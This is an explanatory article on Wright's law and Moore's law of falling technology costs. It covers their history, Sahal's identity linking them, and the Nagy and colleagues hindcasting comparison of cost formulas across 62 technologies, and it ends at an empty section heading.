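# Wright's law: a power law in experience, an exponential in time

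## 1936 to 1975: costs that fall with output and costs that fall with the calendar

Wright's law and Moore's law are two empirical rules about how fast a technology gets cheaper. Under Wright's law, the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Under Moore's law, in the general form that forecasters use, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law alone doesn't determine whether progress slows, stays steady or accelerates over time. Each doubling takes twice as many units as the one before, so progress slows if the production rate stays constant. But if production grows fast enough, each doubling takes less time than the last.

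### Wright's airplanes

Theodore P. Wright was director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, an American aircraft maker. According to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a thesis for the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Wright began to study how cost varies with quantity in 1922. He published his results in 1936. By then the idea had been used in military procurement and scheduling for at least a decade, according to Thompson (2012) in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, and Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve.

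Wright plotted each airplane's cost, or part of it, against the airplane's sequence number. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* describes the result as a falling curve that flattens out, and that becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so that equal distances represent equal ratios. Labor time per airplane fell by about 20% with each doubling of the number built. Materials and overhead also became cheaper, assuming no major design change interrupted the run.

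According to Mishina, Wright's years of collecting produced only two short data series, one covering fewer than 150 airplanes and the other fewer than 40. Wright's curve for total cost nonetheless changes slope at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th airplanes, and the last two changes are far beyond the range of either series.

Wright attributed the fall to several causes. Workers became more proficient and were interrupted by fewer changes, a longer run spread the set-up time over more airplanes, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Mishina points out that this is almost exactly Adam Smith's explanation of why a pin factory with ten workers outproduces ten people working alone. Smith, however, was writing about output per day, not cumulative output. Wright may not have cared about the difference. His factories finished so few airplanes that a monthly rate would have meant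 little, so the sequence number was more practical to plot.

Wright also stated his rule for the average labor of all airplanes built so far. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation* gives an example with a 10% fall per doubling. If the first 10 units cost $100 on average, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. J. R. Crawford, who worked from Second World War data, applied the percentage to the latest unit instead. The choice makes a large difference early in a run. If the first airplane needs 100 hours and the fall is 20% per doubling, the second needs 80 hours under Crawford's rule. Under Wright's, the two must average 80, so the second needs only 60. After many units, hours fall by the same percentage per doubling under both rules, and the latest airplane takes about a third fewer hours than the average.

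### Experience, exponent and learning rate

Experience, written X, is the cumulative amount of an activity so far, usually the number of units ever made. In the unit-cost version, Wright's law makes the cost C of the latest unit a power law of experience:

C = B·X^(−w)

B is the cost of the first unit, and the Wright exponent, w, sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of X multiplies cost by 2^(−w), whether X starts at 10 or 10 million. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−w), is the share of cost that disappears with each doubling. With a learning rate of 20%, 80% of the cost remains, so w is about 0.32, and it takes 1/w, or about 3.1, doublings to cut the cost in half. The aircraft industry's rule of thumb was known as the Eighty Per Cent Curve and the Minus One-third Curve. Both names describe the same curve, since 80% of the cost remains after a doubling and the exponent is roughly minus one-third.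 *An Airframe Production Function*, a study from the research organization RAND, examined how reliable the rule was.

Suppose the first unit costs 100 and the learning rate is 20%.

| Doublings of experience | Units ever made | Cost of the latest unit | Further units needed for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.7 | 1,024 |
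| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.15 | 1,048,576 |

The first ten doublings of cumulative output take 1,023 more units after the first unit and divide the cost by a little over nine. The next ten divide it by the same factor but take more than a million units. So at a factory with steady output, costs fall more slowly over time. If the factory has made 1,000 units and makes 1,000 more each year, the next 20% fall in cost takes one year, the one after that two, and the one after that four.

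Modest differences in the learning rate also compound. After ten doublings, a rate of 10% leaves 35% of the original cost, a rate of 20% leaves 11%, and a rate of 30% leaves less than 3%.

The Boeing B-17 bomber illustrates how closely real data follow such a curve. The first five airplanes of the version that Boeing mass-produced in Seattle, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor per airframe, which is the airplane without its engines and armament. By August 1944 an airframe took 15,316 hours. Boeing then cut production, and in December 1944 an airframe took 21,357 hours. Wright's formula cannot produce such an increase, because cumulative output was still rising. Mishina's power-law fit to the whole run has an exponent of 0.472, or a 27.9% drop in hours with each doubling of cumulative output. Mishina distrusts the fit because its errors are correlated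 from month to month, and a standard regression assumes they are independent.

By the 1950s, researchers already disagreed about whether the line stays straight over a long run. According to Colasuonno's review, the economist Armen Alchian found no end to the decline in his airframe data but could not say what would happen at much larger outputs. P. Guibert and a Boeing study both expected costs to approach a floor. The best argument against an exactly straight line is one Colasuonno takes from Harold Asher, who wrote on airframe costs in 1956. If a total and each of its parts all follow straight lines on logarithmic axes, the parts must have the same slope. Apparently they don't, since Werner Hirsch had measured an average fall of 12.9% per doubling for machining and 24.6% for assembly. For a product that starts out half machining and half assembly, those figures give a combined learning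 rate of about 19% at the first doubling and 15% after ten, because by then machining makes up four fifths of the remaining cost. A curve that bends this slowly is easy to mistake for a straight line over the range that a single factory covers.

### From one plant to whole industries

Wright's rule concerned building one product, and its best-known use was for labor. The Boston Consulting Group, an American strategy consultancy, turned it into a claim about all costs in all industries. Its founder, Bruce Henderson, describes the origin of this claim in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*. One client in a process industry had cut costs for years but survived only as a marginal competitor. He thought the client was following larger rivals down the same cost curve and never caught up. A study of television parts then found that parts for color sets and parts for monochrome sets were getting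 cheaper at very different rates, although the same workers made them in the same factory at the same time. A cost curve could explain the difference if the two kinds of part were at different points on it.

The main evidence for the experience curve came from semiconductors. In 1966 Henderson's firm, BCG, compared prices from the Electronic Industries Association with the industry's cumulative output. For some products, the inflation-adjusted price fell at a steady rate of about 25% per doubling of output. For others, it stayed flat for a long time and then dropped steeply. BCG named the steady decline the experience curve to distinguish it from the learning curve for labor, whose usual rate Henderson put at 10 to 15%, lower than the 20% of the airframe rule. BCG later gave 20 to 30% per doubling as the typical range for the decline in a company's unit costs. By the early 1970s it had built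 a theory of business strategy on the experience curve, in which the firm with the largest market share gains experience fastest and so ends up with the lowest costs.

Wright had plotted the cost of an airplane against the number of that airplane built. The semiconductor study extended the rule from a plant to an industry by plotting market prices against the total output of all producers. But a price includes a profit margin, which can hide a fall in cost for years. Henderson thought the effect so universal that its absence was almost a sign of mismanagement. This view protects the rule from counterexamples by blaming them on the manager. He also wrote, however, that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism.

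### Moore's components

Gordon Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), the article behind Moore's law. In it, he asks how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. Past some point, the extra complexity ruins so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the number that minimized the cost per component was about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

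Moore had drawn his line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the article. His arithmetic was also loose. Ten doublings from 50 components give 51,200, while ten from about 64 give roughly 65,000, the number he printed. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) puts the number of components on a chip at the time at about 60. Moore was confident about the rate over the next few years and less so over the long run, though he saw no reason for it to change for at least ten years. He revised it in 1975, and the version known today is one doubling every two years.

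A count of components is not yet a law about cost. Moore's article contains the link, however, because it also has a forecast that by 1970 a component would cost a tenth of what it cost in 1965. That is a fall of about 37% a year. The general form of Moore's law keeps this exponential fall and drops everything that belongs to chips:

C = C0·e^(−mt)

C0 is the cost at the starting date, t is the time in years since then, and m is the Moore rate, which measures how fast the cost falls. If the cost falls to a tenth in five years, m is 0.46. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years and the chip's cost stays the same, m is 0.35 and each component gets about 29% cheaper per year. In this form the rule can apply to products that have a price but no component count, such as solar panels or chemicals, and each technology has its own m.

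The formula no longer includes output, though output still played some part in Moore's reasoning. He made his cost forecast for 1970 on the condition that manufacturers could produce the larger circuits "in moderate quantities".

### Two straight lines

Both laws are usually judged by eye, on a graph. Taking logarithms of Wright's law gives log C = log B − w·log X, which is a straight line with slope −w when cost and cumulative output are both on logarithmic axes. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, gives the example of solar panels, whose cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of the number installed. Moore's law gives ln C = ln C0 − m·t, which is a straight line with slope −m on a semi-logarithmic graph, where cost is on a logarithmic axis and time is on an ordinary one.

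Wright's law and Moore's law would be easy to tell apart in a factory with constant yearly output. If the factory followed Wright's law, its costs plotted on a log scale against the years would flatten, because each doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the last. If it followed Moore's law, its costs plotted against cumulative output on log-log axes would fall ever more steeply. In most industries, the laws are harder to distinguish. A 1979 proof showed that both graphs are straight when cumulative output grows by the same percentage every year.

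The two laws still have different implications. If a factory closes for five years and nobody else makes its product, Wright's law implies that the next unit will cost about as much as the last one, since no experience has been added. Moore's law implies that the cost will have fallen during the closure, to a tenth of its earlier level at Moore's original rate for components. Under Wright's law, a government can also make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it, which is the implication Clancy draws for renewable energy, whereas under Moore's law the purchases make no difference.

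Economists have also considered elapsed time as an explanation for falling costs. William Fellner used it in place of cumulative output in 1969, and Mishina suggests calling that model learning by thinking, as opposed to learning by doing. The model makes sense if engineers improve a product at a pace that doesn't depend on how many units the factory makes. A straight line on a plot of cost against output doesn't prove that output lowered the cost, since people also buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

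## 1979: why the two laws agree when output grows exponentially

Devendra Sahal published the proof in *A Theory of Progress Functions* (1979). "Progress function" was an older name for a curve like Wright's. The proof is only a few lines of algebra.

### Sahal's identity

Suppose that experience grows exponentially:

X = A·e^(gt)

A is the experience at the starting date, t is the time in years since then, and g is the experience growth rate, the yearly logarithmic rate at which experience grows. Substituting this into Wright's law, C = B·X^(−w), gives

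C = B·(A·e^(gt))^(−w) = B·A^(−w)·e^(−wgt)

B·A^(−w) doesn't change over time. It is the cost at the starting date, C0. The result is therefore Moore's law, C = C0·e^(−mt), with

m = w·g

This relation is Sahal's identity. It means the same yearly fall in cost can come from a steep curve and slow growth or from a shallow curve and fast growth. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w, g and m for 51 products. Among them, caprolactam, a raw material for nylon, and the plastic polypropylene both got about 10% cheaper per year. Caprolactam's learning rate was 40%, but its experience took almost five years to double. Polypropylene's learning rate was only 17%, but its experience doubled every 20 months.

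Sahal's premise is about cumulative output, whereas industry statistics usually give yearly output. Suppose a factory makes one unit in its first year and doubles its output every year. It makes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, so the running totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. The total triples in the second year, but in the fifth it only slightly more than doubles, and its growth keeps getting closer to that of yearly output. In general, if yearly output is q·e^(gt) and has grown at that rate for a long time, adding up all past output gives

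X = ∫ q·e^(gs) ds, from s = −∞ to s = t, = (q/g)·e^(gt)

So experience also grows at the rate g, and it always equals 1/g years of output at the current rate.

Lafond and colleagues used a version of this relation to estimate the output missing from their data, since most of their series begin after the product went on sale. They divided the first recorded year's output by the average yearly growth rate of output. This adds less than a megawatt for solar modules, but about 125 times the first year's output for milk, whose output grew by only about 0.8% a year. They admit that the method is largely untested. It also assumes that output grew exponentially before the records began, so the estimates for slow-growing products already include some of the exponential growth that Sahal's identity requires.

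### Two exponentials always make a power law

The algebra also works backwards. Suppose that cost falls exponentially and experience grows exponentially, and that neither affects the other. The equation for experience can be solved for time, which gives t = ln(X/A)/g. Putting this into Moore's law gives

C = C0·(X/A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. *Learning in Times of Change* (Ferioli and van der Zwaan, 2009) describes growth and cost reduction in energy technologies with separate exponentials in time and shows that the two together are equivalent to a learning curve.

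The derivation doesn't depend on one quantity causing the other to change. If a product gets 10% cheaper every year while a country's population grows by 1% a year, the product's price plotted against the population is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The price appears to fall by more than 99.9% each time the population doubles.

In a more realistic case, a product gets cheaper for reasons unrelated to output, such as advances in basic science, and people buy more of it as its price falls. Suppose each 1% fall in price raises yearly sales by about 3%. Then output grows at three times the Moore rate, so g = 3m and w = m/g = 1/3. This matches the old rule of thumb for airframes, even though production experience has done nothing to lower costs. Lafond and colleagues left this possibility out of their model to keep it simple.

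If Wright's law and Moore's law both hold exactly for the same product, then B·X^(−w) = C0·e^(−mt), and solving for experience, X, shows that it must grow exponentially at the rate m/w. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) made the same point more cautiously in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, writing that the two laws are not necessarily incompatible.

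Neither law implies that output will grow exponentially. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) checked Sahal's identity on 62 technologies and found that cumulative output grew roughly exponentially for almost all of them. "You wouldn't necessarily expect that," Jessika Trancik, a member of the team, said of the finding in Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*.

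### Solar modules

Lafond and colleagues had 41 years of data on solar modules, with prices adjusted for inflation. They calculated how much the logarithm of the price and the logarithm of experience changed each year. The average changes give m and g, and a regression of the price changes on the experience changes gives w. Their estimates for w and g are 0.380 and 0.318 a year. Sahal's identity then gives

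m = 0.380 × 0.318 = 0.121

and the direct estimate of m from prices alone is also 0.121.

These numbers are easier to read as percentages and years:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1 − 2^(−0.380) | 23% |
| Yearly growth of experience | e^(0.318) − 1 | 37% |
| Time for experience to double | ln 2 / 0.318 | 2.2 years |
| Yearly fall in price | 1 − e^(−0.121) | 11% |
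| Time for the price to halve | ln 2 / 0.121 | 5.7 years |

With an exponent of w, the price halves after 1/w, or about 2.6, doublings of experience. Each doubling takes 2.2 years, so the price halves every 5.7 years.

The close match between the two values of m is weaker evidence for Wright's law than it seems. The regression calculates the exponent as

w = Σ(x·y) / Σ(x²)

where x is a year's growth in log experience, y is the same year's fall in log price, and the sums run over all years. If experience grows by the same amount every year, x always equals g, and the formula reduces to the average of y divided by g, which is m/g. Sahal's identity then holds for any series of prices at all, including one that has nothing to do with experience. So a close match shows that experience grew steadily. It doesn't show that experience made the modules cheaper.

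In the same data, the match is much worse for wind turbines. Their experience grew at an average rate of 0.357 a year, but with a standard deviation of 0.337, so growth varied widely from year to year. With an exponent of 0.071, Sahal's identity gives a Moore rate of 0.025, a third below the 0.038 measured directly.

### Other growth paths

Wright's law also gives the rate of cost decline when experience doesn't grow exponentially. The derivative of its logarithmic form with respect to time gives

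m(t) = w·g(t)

Under Wright's law, cost falls at w times the current growth rate of experience. Sahal's identity is the special case in which g is constant. Nagy and colleagues note that if solar production suddenly began to grow faster, only Wright's law would predict a faster fall in costs.

The table below keeps the solar exponent of 0.380 and varies only the growth of experience. In every row the cost starts at 100 and experience initially grows at g = 0.318 a year. In the third row, the growth rate doubles every ten years, so k = 0.069. In the fourth, experience becomes infinite at a date T, here 20 years after the start.

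| Growth of experience | Experience | Cost | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly output | A·(1 + gt) | C0·(1 + gt)^(−w) | 70 | 58 | 51 | 47 |
| Exponential | A·e^(gt) | C0·e^(−wgt) | 55 | 30 | 16 | 8.9 |
| Doubly exponential | A·exp[(g/k)·(e^(kt) − 1)] | C0·exp[−(wg/k)·(e^(kt) − 1)] | 49 | 17 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Towards a finite date T | A·(1 − t/T)^(−gT) | C0·(1 − t/T)^(wgT) | 50 | 19 | 3.5 | 0 |

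With constant output, cost eventually falls as a power of time, and the yearly gain drops from 11% at the start to less than 2% after 20 years. In the long run, the total time elapsed grows about sixfold with each further halving of the cost. With exponential growth in output, the yearly gain stays at 11%. With doubly exponential growth, it rises to 38% after two decades. If output grows towards infinity at a finite date, the yearly gain rises without limit and the cost reaches zero at that date.

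The learning rate is 23% in all four rows, but the number of doublings differs. After 20 years, experience has doubled about three times in the first row, nine times in the second and 20 times in the third. In the fourth, it has doubled infinitely many times, which would take infinitely many units. The shape of the cost curve over time therefore depends on how experience grows.

No industry can follow the fourth path to its end, but an industry could follow it for a while if lower costs or better performance made experience grow faster, as might happen with AI systems that do AI research. The early part of such a path is hard to recognize. Only one of the last two rows shows costs heading for zero at a fixed date, yet for the first 15 years the costs in the two rows differ by less than two points out of the original 100.

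*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures of performance in data storage, data transmission and computing, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. All six improved faster than exponentially. Three kinds of curve fitted about equally well: a double exponential, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and two ordinary exponentials with a change of slope between them. The estimated dates for infinity were too uncertain to be useful. The results count against a constant Moore rate over a century or more, but they don't confirm Wright's law, because the series contain no data on cumulative output.

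Cost never rises in any row of the table, but real costs sometimes do, as the B-17's labor hours did in 1944. According to McNerney and colleagues, the cost per unit of capacity of building American coal-fired power plants fell by a factor of 5.4 between 1902 and 1970 and then rose until 1990, at least partly because new plants needed pollution controls. They argue that a plant with these controls is no longer really the same product, so extrapolating the old curve fails. Extrapolating by Moore's law fails for the same reason, so the two laws can agree and both be wrong.

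### Why cumulative output is so smooth

Cumulative output follows an exponential closely, even though yearly output fluctuates with recessions, shortages and fashions, because adding up many years dampens the fluctuations of any one of them. Suppose an industry has grown by 3% a year for a long time, so that a year's output is about 3% of everything it has ever made. If output drops by half, experience still grows by 1.5% that year instead of 3%. With the solar exponent, Wright's law then predicts that cost will fall by 0.6% instead of 1.1%.

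Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation for the size of this effect. They assumed that output follows a geometric random walk with drift, which means that its logarithm grows each year by g plus a random shock that is independent of earlier shocks. If the growth of output has variance σ_q² and the growth of experience has variance σ_x², then after many years

σ_x² ≈ σ_q²·tanh(g/2)

The hyperbolic tangent tanh(g/2) is close to g/2 when g is small and always below 1. So experience always fluctuates less than output, and the slower an industry grows, the smoother its experience is.

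Their derivation uses a technique for approximating integrals, but a shorter argument gives the same formula when the shocks are small. If output jumps in one year, it stays higher in later years, and experience takes some time to catch up. The deviation of this year's experience growth from its average is therefore a weighted average of this year's shock and all earlier ones. If ρ stands for e^(−g), the weights are 1 − ρ for this year, (1 − ρ)·ρ for last year, (1 − ρ)·ρ² for the year before, and so on. For independent shocks, the variance of a weighted average is σ_q² times the sum of the squared weights, and

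(1 − ρ)²·(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + …) = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = tanh(g/2)

At a growth rate g of 0.1 a year, tanh(g/2) is 0.05, so experience growth has 5% of the variance of output growth, or about 22% of its standard deviation.

The formula is a rough guide for any single product. For solar modules, output growth had a standard deviation of 0.202, so the formula predicts 0.080 for experience growth, but the measured value was 0.133. One likely reason is that real shocks are not independent, and several good years in a row don't cancel out the way good and bad years do. Lafond and colleagues judged that the formula worked fairly well across all 51 products. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) also reports the damping in production data.

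The formula is also accurate only for small shocks. Zadourian and Klümper (2017), in *Exact probability distribution function for the volatility of cumulative production*, worked out the full distribution of experience growth for shocks of any size and shape. Their result reduces to the same formula when shocks are small. Experience fluctuates more than the formula predicts for medium-sized shocks, and less for very large ones.

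Because experience grows smoothly, Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart. In a given year, Moore's law predicts a fall of m in the logarithm of cost, and Wright's law predicts a fall of w times that year's growth in experience. The predictions differ only when experience grows unusually fast or slowly. Lafond and colleagues show that if experience grows at exactly the same rate every year, even the expected size of the forecast errors is the same under both laws.

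Their estimates also show roughly how many years of data it would take to tell the two laws apart. For vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC, the exponent is 0.613 and the standard deviation of experience growth is 0.008. The two predictions therefore typically differ by about 0.5% in a given year, while the price fluctuates by about 5% for other reasons. If those fluctuations are independent from year to year, it would take about 400 years of data for the difference to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the series covers only 11. For solar modules, whose experience grew much less evenly, the same calculation gives about 33 years, and the series is just long enough. Even for solar modules, the typical yearly deviation in the logarithm of the price is 0.145 from Wright's law, compared with 0.153 from Moore's law.

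## 2000 to 2013: rival cost laws tested on 62 technologies

A single product's records are usually too short to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law, so researchers pooled the records of many products. By then they had more than two formulas to compare, because others had proposed different explanations for why costs fall.

### Scale, experience and time

In *Debunking the Learning Curve* (1982), Charles Goddard of Bell Labs argued that cost depends on how much an industry makes per year. Growing demand gives manufacturers a reason and the money to install more machinery and process larger batches. Without growth, they largely stop doing either. Goddard worked from data on American integrated circuits and called the relation between cost and yearly output the opportunity curve. He didn't dispute that costs follow Wright's law, but he objected that cumulative output mixes yearly output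 with time and so "hides more than it reveals".

The two formulas differ most when output falls. Unlike Wright's, Goddard's formula can account for the rise in labor hours per B-17 after Boeing cut production in 1944.

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, studied 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company, using its detailed cost and research records and accounts from its staff. The link between cost and experience was strongest for chemicals the company had made a special effort to improve, mainly through research on the production process. Production experience had rarely prompted or guided that research. But the company expected high sales of chemicals it had already made in large quantities, and expected sales influenced which projects it chose. Saving one cent per kilogram is worth $10,000 a year if the company makes a million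 kilograms annually, but only $100 if it makes ten thousand. So cumulative output could predict falling costs even if nobody learned anything from producing.

In 2009, the economist William Nordhaus combined experience with a time trend to allow for progress that would have happened anyway. Another variant of Wright's law assumes that experience takes a year to affect cost.

Nagy and colleagues tested these four formulas alongside the two original laws. In the table, q is the current year's output and s is the exponent for scale. X includes the current year's output, so X − q is experience through the previous year.

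| Formula | Unit cost | What lowers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | C0·e^(−mt) | Time |
| Wright | B·X^(−w) | All output so far |
| Wright, lagged | B·(X − q)^(−w) | All output up to last year |
| Goddard | B·q^(−s) | This year's output |
| Sinclair and colleagues | B·q^(−s)·(X − q)^(−w) | This year's output and all earlier output |
| Nordhaus | B·e^(−mt)·X^(−w) | Time and all output so far |

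The formula named after Sinclair and colleagues has no term for research spending, although research was the main source of the cost reductions they found. It instead combines Goddard's idea with Wright's.

If output grows exponentially, all six formulas describe the same curve. Yearly output is then a fixed share of experience, so replacing X with q or with X − q changes only the constant B, and Goddard's exponent s equals Wright's w. A test can therefore distinguish the formulas only when output grows unevenly.

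### Forecasts by doublings

In *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve*, Alberth (2008) reported that forecasts from experience were "vastly superior" to forecasts from time. An earlier working paper, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007), describes the procedure for testing the experience curve on 12 technologies, including the Ford Model T, memory chips, solar modules, Brazilian ethanol and gas-fired power plants. Alberth fitted a curve to the first two data points and forecast the price after one to six further doublings of experience. He then compared the forecasts with the recorded prices, added the next data point and repeated the process.

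He measured his forecast horizon in doublings, whereas Nagy and colleagues later measured theirs in years. One doubling typically took two to six years. He could make up to 130 forecasts one doubling ahead, but only four technologies had enough data for forecasts six doublings ahead.

Alberth found that the forecast errors were centered close to zero on a logarithmic scale, but in money the forecasts were too low on average. For example, if a forecast of $10 is equally likely to be half or twice the true price, the true price is either $20 or $5, which average $12.50. More data reduced the bias, but the spread of the logarithmic errors grew by about 50%. Giving recent years more weight also reduced the bias and usually increased the spread.

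Some individual forecasts were poor. For electricity from combined-cycle gas plants, which use their waste heat to run a second turbine, forecasts two doublings ahead missed by as much as 18%, although the cost fell by only 22% over the whole 16 years of data. For Brazilian ethanol, Alberth estimated how much extra buyers would have to pay in total before ethanol became as cheap as petrol. His estimates were off by more than a factor of ten until buyers had paid about 70% of that total.

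The choice of products may partly explain the large advantage of experience over time as a predictor of cost. Sony's output of laser diodes doubled 13 times between 1982 and 1994. In their own data on laser diodes, Lafond and colleagues measured an average experience growth rate of 0.82 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.63. When a product starts from almost nothing, its first doublings come quickly and later ones take longer, so a time trend fitted to the early years predicts too large a fall in cost. A few such products can decide the outcome in a sample of 12.

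### Hindcasting with 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues used a larger and less selective sample. They searched research articles, government reports and market research for products with at least ten consecutive years of data on both yearly output and cost or price. The product also had to keep the same functional unit, such as a kilogram or a kilowatt-hour. They accepted everything that met these conditions, which gave them 62 inflation-adjusted series of 10 to 39 years. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* lists aluminum, manganese, beer, computers, solar cells and aircraft among the industries. Trancik, one of the researchers, told MIT's news office, "The data to test the hypotheses is hard to come by."

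They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means applying a forecasting rule to past data as if the later data were unknown. For a product with records from 1960 to 1980, for example, they would take the position of a forecaster in 1970, fit each formula to the earlier data by least squares, and forecast the cost in each later year. They would then do the same from every other possible starting year. A Moore's law forecast needs only the date. For the other formulas, they used the industry's actual output in the later years.

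The error of a forecast was

e = log(actual cost) − log(forecast cost)

with logarithms to base 10. An error of 0.3 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of two, whether the product cost a few cents or thousands of dollars. This makes it possible to compare beer with transistors.

Nagy and colleagues made forecasts by extending the fitted trend line rather than starting from the latest observed price. If a product's price was 10% above its trend, they forecast that it would be back on the trend the next year. Their forecasts therefore had sizable errors from the start. They kept this method because earlier researchers had presented the formulas the same way and because its errors were more stable.

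The hindcasts produced 37,745 errors, but these are far from independent. Forecasts made in 1970 for 1980 and 1981 come from the same fitted line, and an oil crisis in 1979 would spoil both. Simply averaging the errors and treating each as separate evidence would make small differences between the formulas look much more certain than they are. The researchers instead fitted one statistical model to all of them:

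√|e| = (a_law + a_tech) + (b_law + b_tech)·h + noise

Here h is the forecasting horizon in years. The two a terms give the error at the start, and the two b terms give its growth per year. In each pair, one term depends on the formula and the other on the technology. The researchers used the square root because, of the transformations they tried, it worked best with errors that grow linearly. The model also allows the noise to be larger where the expected error is larger, and to be similar for forecasts with nearby starting and target years.

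Fitting a separate line for each of the 62 technologies under each of the five formulas would have required 620 parameters. The model has only 16, because it treats the technology terms as random draws from one common distribution. This assumes all technologies get cheaper through the same kind of process and differ only in their parameters. The data fit this assumption fairly well, since only one technology fell outside the region that should contain 95% of them.

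### Wright first, Moore close behind

Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. For all five formulas in the final comparison, the square root of the error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. If it starts at 0.17 and grows by 0.025 a year, a typical forecast is wrong by about 9% after one year, 50% after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after 20 years.

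Goddard's formula had a significantly higher starting error than any of the others, probably because yearly output fluctuates much more than cumulative output. Suppose s is 0.38, the solar exponent, and a recession halves output. Goddard's formula then predicts that cost will jump by 30% within the year, whereas Wright's law predicts that it will fall a little less than usual.

The researchers concluded that cumulative output contains information that yearly output lacks, and that this suggests a learning effect in addition to economies of scale. The evidence for learning is weak, however, because Moore's law, which uses no output data, also outperformed Goddard's formula at short horizons. Wright's law may have outperformed Goddard's formula simply because cumulative output grows smoothly. The researchers also noted that Goddard's formula performed nearly as well, which they took as a sign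 that scale matters.

At long horizons, the errors of the formula from Sinclair and colleagues grew significantly faster than those of Wright's law, the lagged version of Wright's law, and Goddard's formula. The researchers attribute this to the formula's extra parameter. Wright's law outperformed Moore's by a margin of borderline significance. A difference this large would appear about one time in 20 if the two were equally good. But the researchers compared all ten pairs of the five formulas on both starting error and error growth, and in 20 comparisons chance alone would produce about one such result.

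Lafond and colleagues later compared the two laws on 51 products, fitting each law to only five yearly changes at a time and starting every forecast from the latest price. Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate, and in the vast majority of cases both forecasts were wrong in the same direction by a similar amount. Most of the data came from the same database as the earlier test, so the similar result mainly shows that the small difference in accuracy doesn't depend on the statistical method.

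### Why the Nordhaus formula failed

Nagy and colleagues dropped the sixth formula, Nordhaus's, from the final comparison because its forecast errors were large and erratic, even though it fitted past data well. This is typical of overfitting, in which a formula with too many adjustable parameters fits the random variation in past data.

Suppose, for example, that experience has grown steadily at 0.2 a year while cost has fallen at 0.1 a year. Each row of the table fits that history perfectly, because m + 0.2w is always 0.1. The last column gives the predicted fall in cost if experience growth later slows to 0.1 a year.

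| Time trend, m | Exponent, w | Past yearly fall | Yearly fall after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first row is pure Moore's law and the second is pure Wright's law. In the third, cost would rise over time without new experience. With real data, which row a least-squares fit selects depends on small irregularities, even when those irregularities are only noise. Wright's law and Moore's law avoid this problem because each leaves out one of the two variables. Nordhaus had warned that such data can hardly be used to separate learning from other progress.

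### Beer and transistors

The error depends much less on the choice of law than on the choice of technology. Across the five laws, the starting error varied by about 0.03 and its yearly growth by about 0.004. Across technologies, they varied by about 0.27 and 0.033, or eight to nine times as much.

If forecasts start with the same error of 0.17, the typical error ten years ahead is 47% for the formula whose error grows most slowly and 59% for the one whose error grows fastest. Among the technologies, the corresponding errors are 14% and a factor of 2.1. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast. A forecaster would therefore gain more from knowing how erratic a product's costs have been than from knowing which law to apply.

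### Checking Sahal's identity

Sahal's identity, m = w·g, would explain why Wright's law and Moore's law performed so similarly. To check it, Nagy and colleagues fitted three straight lines for each technology. The slope of log cost against log experience gave w, the slope of log cost against time gave m, and the slope of log experience against time gave g. They plotted w against m/g. If the identity held exactly, every point would lie on the line w = m/g. The 62 points cluster tightly along that line, and they concluded that Sahal was right.

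The three estimates are not fully independent, because they all come from the same two series. As with solar modules, w equals m/g if experience grows steadily, whatever happens to cost. The same equality holds if cost follows Wright's law exactly, however experience grows, because log cost is then a constant plus a multiple of log experience, and its slope over time is the same multiple of the slope of log experience. A point can therefore lie far from the line only if experience grew unevenly and cost departed from Wright's law.

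So the clustering alone can't show which of the two conditions holds. The roughly exponential growth of experience is enough to explain most of it, although the fits ranged from very good to rather poor, partly because many series are short and noisy. The plot therefore provides little evidence that experience lowers cost.

### Limits of the test

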